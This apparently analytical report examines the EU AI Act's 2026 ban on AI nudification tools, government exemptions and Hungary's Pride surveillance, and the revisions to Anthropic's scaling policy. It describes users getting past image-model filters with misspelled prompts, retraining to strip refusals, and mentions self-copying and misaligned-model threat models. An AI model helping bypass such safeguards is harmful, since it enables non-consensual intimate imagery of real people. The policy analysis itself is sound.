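In a hypothetical case, a start-up runs a photo editor for online shops on its own website. Its filter rejects any request that contains one of fifty words, such as "naked". Users discover that common misspellings get past the filter, and the editor then undresses the person in an uploaded photo about eight times in ten. Two women complain and the start-up adds the misspellings to its list, but within a week users have found new ones.

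The start-up sells a tool for product photos and never intended this outcome. But the outcome was foreseeable after the Grok scandal, and users can reproduce it by changing a letter or two in a request, so the case depends on the safeguards. The preamble suggests several, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering finished pictures and giving people a way to report abuse. If comparable companies check finished pictures and the start-up checks only the words of the request, an authority has a strong case. It can act before there is another victim, because the ban covers putting the system on the market.

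Suppose the start-up then installs software that checks every picture before the user sees it. The failure rate falls to one in 50,000, and staff fix reported failures within a day. The start-up would probably comply, though the law doesn't specify a failure rate that would guarantee compliance.

The answer also changes if the start-up publishes a properly safeguarded model for anyone to download and somebody retrains it to remove the refusals. Koever explains that the modified model then counts as a new system, and that the person who modified it is liable for it.

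### Industry practice as part of the legal standard

Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The companies that build image models develop many of these measures, choose which to adopt and know best how well they work. Their practice therefore helps set the legal standard, even without lobbying or bad faith.

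It can raise the standard as well as lower it. Once a large company shows that a stronger filter works at a reasonable cost, its rivals will struggle to defend weaker ones. The standard suits a case like Grok rather well, because a provider is easy to fault if its chatbot digitally undresses strangers on request while competing products block such requests.

It works less well when all companies share a weakness. Koever says that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get around these blocks. A small provider could copy the market leaders and argue that nobody does better. That argument should not be enough, because the safeguards must also demonstrably work. Still, an authority would have to decide what "sufficiently" means, and the companies hold much of the evidence on failure rates.

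Guidance on such questions was unfinished when the ban began. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than five weeks after the start date. Companies can use the consultation to argue for a lenient reading of "adequate", and victims' groups for a strict one. The final guidelines are unlikely to settle every dispute, since the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation of the bans to the EU's Court of Justice. Legislators had accepted missing guidance as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but not this ban.

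### Objections to the drafting and the procedure

Some of the sharpest criticism came from groups that usually want stricter AI rules. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organizations including Amnesty International and Access Now jointly accept that the harms are severe but warn that a broadly worded ban on intimate images could hurt people it should not target. They expect providers to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult content, sexual health information and research. They also object to holding a provider liable merely because other people can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). According to Koever, AlgorithmWatch, one of the nine, had separately warned that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple free research and leave the market to a few large companies.

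Legislators responded to much of this in the preamble. The European Union calls the bans "closely tailored" because the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual ones, and requires only reasonable measures from providers whose systems have another purpose. Providers may continue to develop the technical capabilities involved. Their duties after someone circumvents a safeguard depend on how they release the system, including whether they release it as open source.

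This reasonably addresses the worry about open models, but only partly addresses the one about jailbreaking. Providers must still anticipate foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and many jailbreaks need only a cleverly worded request.

The reply is least convincing about excessive filtering. A provider cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented, so the easiest way to comply is to refuse all nude pictures of real people. The law allows consensual images, but it does not penalize a company for refusing to make them.

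EDRi also objects to the procedure. The Act already allowed for new bans through the annual review under Article 112, and the groups argue that negotiators bypassed both this review and the public consultation that should have accompanied it. They suspect that a popular ban helped make a deregulatory package look protective. Emotion recognition in policing and migration stayed legal, partly, they argue, because its victims receive little political and media attention.

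The preamble mentions the review, then justifies the amendment by citing the spread of nudifiers and an "urgent need" for a prohibition. Urgency is a good reason to act quickly, and the review could only have led to another proposal. But urgency does not fully resolve the concern about precedent. Legislators signed two new bans into law about six months after the January outcry, and a majority that wanted to remove a ban could use the same shortcut.

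### The first days of the ban

The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had obtained consent, which is weak evidence that they had.

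Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated portrait. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. These results suggest weak filters but do not prove a violation, because the ban protects only identifiable real people. Regulators would have a similar problem if they tested a volunteer's photo, because the resulting picture would be consensual. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full insight into how the sites process photos or a protected way to test them with donated images of real people.

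A day after the ban took effect, only one leading site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, but operators had known the date for more than four months.

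Schilling had helped organize a letter from 81 MEPs to the Commission a week earlier. The Greens' press release about it, *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), criticizes Austria, Belgium and Croatia for still having no authority to enforce the ban, almost sixteen months after the deadline for naming one. The MEPs wanted the Commission to start investigating on the ban's first day, without waiting for complaints, and to take legal action against states that had named no authority. Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator the central role and has set aside money for it. But its parliament had not yet approved the necessary law, and The Brussels Times reports that no vote had been scheduled.

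Other countries were further along. Koever reports more than forty new positions at Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, while Ireland's AI office was five months old. People in any member state can also go to court themselves. But fines alone may not deter the smallest operators. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower ceiling on fines for small companies applies here too. A nudifier with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000. An order to leave the market would probably hurt it more.

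The Commission started with the companies through which users find these apps, asking Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta on the day the ban began what they were doing to stop nudifiers from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because Article 5 of the AI Act binds those who provide or use a banned system, not those who only advertise or list it. Shultz and colleagues want to close this gap with duties for app stores, payment companies and website hosts.

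The AI Office is responsible for Grok because Grok is part of a very large platform. The preamble directs officials to look first at the risk assessments and audits already required of X under the Digital Services Act. It also lets them use information from an investigation under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. In a case under the new ban, X could therefore refuse to let officials use the evidence that the Commission has gathered in its platform investigation of Grok.

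## Exceptions that let governments use banned AI

Legislators aimed the 2026 bans on intimate images mainly at companies. Several of the original bans matter more to governments, and these have the widest gaps. Armed forces and intelligence services can disregard Article 5 when they use a system only for their own work. Police may scan the faces of a crowd under certain conditions, and border guards may use software that is supposed to read emotions. Governments secured these exceptions during the negotiations over the original Act, so the AI Omnibus did not create them.

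### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the entire Act, including Article 5, if someone sells, installs or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies no matter who does the work, so a private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service has the same exemption as the service.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines treat a system with both security and police uses as covered by the Act. A company that offers the same facial recognition product to the police and an intelligence service must therefore comply with the Act as the product's provider. Under the Act's preamble, a military system is also covered if someone uses it for policing, even temporarily.

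If an intelligence service rates residents by their political contacts and uses the ratings only to look for foreign agents, the ban on social scoring does not apply. The exemption would not cover a city that got the ratings from the service and used them to allocate housing. But outsiders would have to learn that the system exists before they could challenge it, and the government decides how to describe its purpose. Preventing a terrorist attack, for example, can be police work, which the Act covers, or national security work, which it does not. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights apply in both cases.

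### When police may scan faces in public

The ban on live facial recognition covers "real-time remote biometric identification", which means comparing passers-by with a database as they pass, usually without their knowledge. Police may do this in public places only where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
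- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law allowing them, and the state may set stricter limits. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. They may scan only to confirm the identity of a person they are already looking for, and they must limit the search in time and area. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

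After each use, the police must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities, which report to the Commission once a year. The written requirements are demanding, but the public will see only the totals that the Commission publishes. The ban also does not fully bind Denmark and Ireland, because of special protocols to the EU treaties.

Two other bans have exceptions for the police. The police may not predict crime from profiles, but they may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. They may also sort lawfully acquired images, for example by hair or eye color, despite the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits.

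### How the facial recognition ban changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission, Parliament and the Council started from very different positions.

| Text | Live facial recognition by police | Facial recognition on recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Ban, with exceptions for crime victims and missing children, imminent threats and terrorism, and suspects in 32 kinds of offence with maximum sentences of at least three years | High-risk, no ban |
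| Council position, December 2022 | Wider exceptions, including threats to critical infrastructure and further offences with maximum sentences of at least five years | High-risk, no ban |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Ban without exceptions, for private users as well as police | Ban, unless a judge approves a targeted search over a serious crime already committed |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban with the three exceptions above | High-risk, with a duty to obtain approval and a ban on untargeted police use |

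Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, after rejecting an attempt by center-right members to restore exceptions. It gave up the complete ban in the final negotiations of December 2023. In return, the final Act halved the Commission's list of offences, raised the sentence threshold and added the rights assessment and registration. The rules on live scanning by police are therefore stricter than the Commission proposed, but much weaker than what Parliament had voted for.

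Governments won more on national security. The Commission had proposed to exempt only systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Council extended the exemption to defence and national security. Parliament did not, but the final Act follows the Council's version.

France pressed hardest for these exceptions, according to a January 2025 account by the journalism team Investigate Europe, which drew on records of closed meetings between national ambassadors. France also had its own project to protect. In May 2023, to prepare for the 2024 Olympics, it had legalized software that searches video for abandoned bags or unusual crowd movements, although the law excluded facial recognition. But France could not have set the Council's position alone. Germany's governing parties had agreed in 2021 that EU law should rule out biometric recognition in public places, yet they accepted a Council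 text that allowed it.

This episode fits the claim that law moves lobbying to the legislature, except that the lobbyists here were governments with votes in the Council. They were part of the rule-maker, so they did not have to persuade an outside one to exempt them.

### The governments' reasons and the critics' reply

Governments defend the police exceptions by citing urgent cases. If a man abducts a child near a railway station, officers may have an hour before he boards a train. Software can compare every face on the platforms with the child's photo, which a few officers cannot do. The same reasoning applies to finding a known terrorist suspect on the way to a crowded event. A complete ban would forbid these searches even with a judge's approval.

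EU governments argue that the EU has no legal power to regulate their intelligence services through an AI law, even if legislators wanted to. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

Critics of the police exceptions reply that the search for one child scans everyone else on the platforms. The cameras, software and databases must be in place before the emergency, and they remain afterwards. A later government can use them for other purposes by changing a national law or ignoring the conditions. People who fear this may stay away from a protest even if nobody ever switches the software on. In AlgorithmWatch (2025), a press release about a petition to the Commission, several groups demanded a full EU-wide ban on face recognition in public spaces.

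On the treaties, critics can cite 2020 rulings on telephone and internet data, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself stop EU law from applying. Those cases concerned duties that states had imposed on telecoms companies, and the Court distinguished them from measures that a state carries out entirely by itself. The treaties therefore probably required some exemption for intelligence services, but it is less clear that they required one for every company selling to those services.

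The argument for the exception in Article 5 is stronger than the argument for the one in Article 2(3). The need to find an abducted child supports a narrow exception that requires a judge's approval, a time limit and a record of each use, which is roughly what Article 5 contains. It does not support Article 2(3), which exempts a system without requiring any of these safeguards.

### Emotion recognition by police and border guards

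The ban on inferring people's emotions applies only at work and in education. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff are cheerful, but a border guard may use similar software to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The Act classifies such systems, including lie detectors for police and migration authorities, as high-risk.

Parliament's 2023 position would have extended the ban to law enforcement and border management, but the final text dropped both. EDRi and its partners object to this gap and also consider the ban's exception for medical or safety reasons opaque.

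The difference is hard to justify by the quality of the technology. Legislators based the ban partly on the weak scientific basis for reading emotions from faces or voices, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. The science is no stronger at a border, where travelers come from many cultures and a wrong result could lead officials to deny someone asylum. The Act's other reason, the unequal power between employer and employee or school and pupil, applies at least as strongly to a border guard and a refugee.

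The high-risk duties offer some protection, but the Omnibus postponed them. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analyzing them, but it exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes, so a suspect may never find out that one was used.

The ban on live facial recognition also does not cover borders. It applies to publicly accessible places, and the Act's preamble excludes border control areas and prisons from that category.

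### Selling banned systems abroad

The bans in Article 5 apply only to sales on the EU market and to use connected with the EU. A company in Milan may therefore develop software that infers religion from faces and sell it to a police force outside the EU, as long as neither the system nor its results come back to the EU. EDRi and its partners argue that such companies profit from human rights violations abroad.

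Parliament tried to close this gap in 2023 by proposing to extend the Act to EU-based companies that supply prohibited systems elsewhere, but the final text left this out. Separate EU rules on dual-use goods require export licenses for some surveillance technology, particularly where the buyer may use it for repression. National authorities decide case by case, so they can approve the export of a product that is illegal in every member state.

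As a minimum standard, Article 5 limits what happens in the EU more than what EU companies may build. One defense of this gap is that the AI Act is mainly a law about products on the EU market, and that other countries should set their own rules. That is reasonable for a toy or a lift, but it is a poor defense for a system that legislators banned because it violates human dignity, since the people it harms abroad have the same dignity.

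### Hungary's law against Pride marches

Hungary soon became a test of how the police exceptions work when a government ignores their purpose. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had a large majority, changed three laws within 24 hours without public debate. The new rules took effect on 15 April, ten weeks after the EU bans did.

A legal analysis by EDRi shows how the changes worked together. The law on assemblies now banned gatherings that broke an earlier ban in Hungary's child protection law on depicting or promoting homosexuality. The law on infractions, which are offences less serious than crimes, made it an infraction to attend a banned gathering. The law on facial recognition let police use the technology in proceedings for any infraction, including attending Budapest Pride and jaywalking.

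A constitutional amendment further supported the ban by placing children's rights above every other right except the right to life, according to a note from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) that spring. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. In a later submission to a United Nations expert, the Committee (2025) added that the state could collect these fines like taxes and that the person fined had no effective remedy.

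The purpose was the easy part of the legal case against the law. Attending a march is not one of the sixteen crimes listed in the Act, and it does not carry a four-year prison sentence. Nobody was missing, and nobody suspected the marchers of terrorism. So if the police used live facial recognition, no exception applied.

The hard question was whether the recognition was live. The Hungarian authorities said it was not, but the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Suppose a camera records a woman at a march. If the system identifies her ten minutes later, while she is still marching and officers could stop her, this should count as real-time. If an official runs the same footage through the system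 three weeks later and sends her a fine, it probably does not.

Four civil liberties groups argued in ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that the law violated the Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, agreed and also saw a breach of data protection rules (Zsiros, *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, 2025).

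The AI Act offers very little protection to a woman who is identified from footage of a march and fined three weeks later. It forbids police to search recorded footage in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person, but this rule is among the high-risk duties that have been postponed. Until those duties apply, opponents of retrospective scanning have to rely on data protection law for the police and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The law treats scanning done hours or days later very differently from live scanning, although the marcher loses her anonymity in both cases.

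### The Commission's response and the 2025 marches

The Commission promised to examine the law. A spokesperson said the law's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. That was legally correct, but it meant the answer depended on facts that the Hungarian police controlled. No case under the AI Act appears to have followed. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* warned that inaction would encourage other member states to follow Hungary's example.

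The Commission had reasons for caution, since the Act's powers of investigation had not yet taken effect and national authorities supervise police systems. The Commission could still have sued Hungary before the Court of Justice, as it can whenever a member state breaks EU law, but such cases are slow.

Meanwhile the police enforced the ban on marches by prohibiting one planned for June 2025, and Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, upheld the decision on 20 June. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that the organizers then announced a protest against the ban itself, for the same route and time. The police banned that too, saying the organizers had merely "repackaged" the march.

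Budapest's city government held Pride anyway on 28 June, with a crowd that the organizers estimated at 350,000 to 400,000. In *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*, Kárpáti summarizes a commentary by the news site EUobserver, which reported that trucks along the route carried cameras of the kind used for biometric identification, and that the authorities opened no cases against people who had only attended because there were so many. Prosecutors did charge Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organized a banned Pride march in the city of Pécs that autumn.

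The AI Act deserves little credit for the absence of fines, because enforcement against hundreds of thousands of people was impractical. A march of three hundred would not have had that protection.

### What changed after the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, and Magyar took office in May. Also in April, the Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition in Hungary's child protection law violated EU law. The Commission had begun that case in July 2021. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel because of the ruling.

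Budapest Pride took place on 27 June 2026 without a police ban, but the provision the police had used to ban the 2025 march was still in force. According to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules, and offered to amend them if civil groups thought it necessary. Six such groups asked the government to repeal the ban on assemblies, restore the older facial recognition law and consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports.

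In an interview with Czene (2026), *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, explained why the police decision not to ban Budapest Pride was not enough. He noted that the police could have relied on the Court's ruling but had given no reasons. The same provision had led to a ban under one government and to none under the next, which suggested to him that the police were following politics. A later government could use the provision again and cite the Kúria's 2025 decisions.

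On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to soften the child protection law. The new wording no longer bans portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity. *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that it protects minors from material that could seriously harm their development. Human rights groups welcomed the reform but still saw decisive gaps, according to *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026).

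The reform removes the main ground for banning Pride, because the law on assemblies refers to the old prohibition. It does not itself narrow the power to use facial recognition, which is in a different law and covers every infraction. That power was still in force in late June, and it is unclear whether parliament has since repealed it. If it has not, the police can still use the technology against someone who commits a petty offence at any other protest.

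## Anthropic's promise to pause training, 2023 to 2026

Legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026 and kept all the original bans. That same year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had made the promise in September 2023 and kept it in place for 29 months, and there is no public sign that it ever paused training because of it.

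### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 covered plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

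Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before it trained a model of that level. These mainly protected against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run it. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model. At level 3, for example, they had to be strong enough that leading experts could spend dozens of hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model without succeeding.

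Because of this design, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could comply with the safeguards.

To know when to stop, Anthropic had to test models during training. It planned a test each time effective compute, roughly the computing power used to train a model adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the compute at which real danger would begin. If a model trained with 100 units fell just short of triggering the warning, the next test would come at 400 units and the danger would begin at about 600, so the company should still get a warning before then.

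If tests indicated danger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it could resume once it had written better tests and updated the policy. If the danger was real, it could not resume until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic had to restrict access to the weights, and executives had to consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

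In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the promise to pause training "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. According to a footnote in the policy, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception to the promise was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

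The board could still amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

### Changes in 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reworded the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This still implied a pause, but Anthropic now described the required safeguards more by their results than by specific measures, which left more to its own judgment.

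Version 2.0 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception had required something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but a year later one careless competitor could be enough. GovAI calls the new exception an escape clause and concludes that it made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

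Anthropic also changed its testing rules. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one area around the sixfold safety margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. But it responded to the late tests by extending the regular interval from three months to six, and to the missing margin by dropping the fixed figure, because nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely. These corrections may have been sensible, but they also show how easily a company can change a rule of its own that it has broken.

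Version 2.1, from March 2025, removed the duty to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. In 2023, Anthropic had used that duty to explain why it could leave the higher levels blank. But version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the threshold for automated AI research into two.

In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it feared at this level was more likely to come from users who got around the filters.

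In the same month, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time, including classifiers, AI filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. It did so as a precaution, without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. This was the policy's clearest success. In explaining the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters and that the safeguards placed a reasonable burden on the company.

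### What version 3.0 replaced

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It kept the existing safeguards but removed the general promise to hold back a model until its risks were acceptable.

| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | A published explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks |
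| Competitors | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones | Anthropic adds the strongest safeguards only if rivals have them too or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from the most capable states | Required of Anthropic at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates research | A full safety argument once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work towards published goals once AI doubles the pace of AI progress |

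The rule in the last row was close to taking effect. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. But it conceded that this ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause.

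Version 3.0 still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined by the same doubling of progress. One arises when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The delay could therefore last most of eight months if Anthropic were eight months ahead, but would be very short if it were only two weeks ahead.

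In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safety before going further. The duty does not apply if even one of these competitors can't make the argument. Anthropic itself judges the evidence, and it admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to be sure.

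If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. Version 3.1, from April, added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is with or without a policy.

### Roadmap, Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic offered more openness in place of the promise. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has committed to report whether it meets them and to avoid weakening them just because it can't meet them. By April it had met two, one of which was to launch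 several ambitious security research projects.

The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why the company thinks it is right to continue. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. Employees with regular clearance can read it without redactions.

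Version 3.0 requires an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish their criticism. Version 3.2, from late April, gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Defenders of flexible rules can fairly point out that this change tightened the policy within ten weeks of the rewrite.

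### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. It adds that it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It had hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time models became really dangerous. Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but no government had imposed the strict safeguards that the higher levels called for. Anthropic doubted that it could build these alone. It cites a report by the American research institute RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

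The thresholds had also proved much vaguer than expected. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.

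If reaching a risk threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a strong reason to decide that it has not reached it. GovAI gives this incentive as another justification for the rewrite. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop may report it more honestly.

### The critics' case

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique by the AI blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. It quotes at length Oliver Habryka, who recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state hackers. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, pointed to the bold type on the policy's second page and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger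 has since said that he was describing what the policy's thresholds were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so changing it did not violate its terms. But the company benefited from the impression that its commitments were firmer than that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement". Thomas also says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions with the old promise after that.

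Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Habryka thinks a commitment that a company can drop in that situation was never a real commitment. But Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, and that it should still answer for having made the promise. thezvi agrees that changing the policy openly was better than quietly violating it later.

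GovAI's analysts at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, because a public pause commitment made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a strong warning to governments. They became more positive after looking more closely at the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They also admit they never thought a pause was likely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and the last was the best of the three.

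Their remaining criticism is the practical one that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have made commitments that didn't depend on what competitors did, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for the Roadmap, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. GovAI also worries that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

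### Was the original promise credible?

Anthropic's own reasoning makes the old promise look doubtful. A company that believes a lone pause does harm whenever rivals continue will want to break its promise just when the promise applies. Anthropic had also foreseen competition, since in the 2023 footnote it considered what other companies' models might do and rejected that as an excuse.

A simple model shows what the promise needed. Suppose the company thinks a pause would do good worth *B* if rivals also stop, and harm worth *H* if they don't, and that they will stop with probability *p*. Breaking the promise would cost it *R* in trust, staff and public standing. It keeps the promise only if

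*pB* + *R* ≥ (1 − *p*)*H*.

If *B* and *H* are both 50 and *p* is 0.1, the expected good is 5 and the expected harm is 45. The company will pause only if it would lose at least 40 by breaking its word. The 2024 escape clause reduced that loss, because Anthropic could go ahead and still claim to be following its policy. Announcing the change before any pause was due probably reduced it further. In February 2026 Anthropic got bad headlines and lost trust, but this was evidently a smaller loss than it expected from keeping the promise.

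Anthropic had hoped to raise *p* by leading rivals or governments to adopt the same rule, so that it would not have to pause alone. Many companies did copy the framework, but Anthropic did not come to believe that they would pause when it did.

A promise can be valuable even if it may become hard to keep. Lenders in seventeenth-century England wanted promises that the king would later regret, and Parliament's consent made those promises believable. No outside body had comparable power over Anthropic. Its promise was therefore credible for safeguards that it could build in time and at an affordable cost, as it did in May 2025, but much less credible for a long pause that it would have to make alone.

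Anthropic's estimate of *H* is also open to question because it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing this. The harm must also depend on how long the pause lasts. A two-year pause might well make Anthropic irrelevant, but a pause of a few weeks would not, so the argument against an open-ended promise does not rule out a promise to pause briefly.

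### What the Risk Reports and METR's review found

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of its policy. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require a review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

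The second report appeared in mid-August, within the six-month limit, and ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months and that had made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks too favorable. The classifiers belong to the level 3 protections, which survived the rewrite of the policy and which Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, but they had not worked as described.

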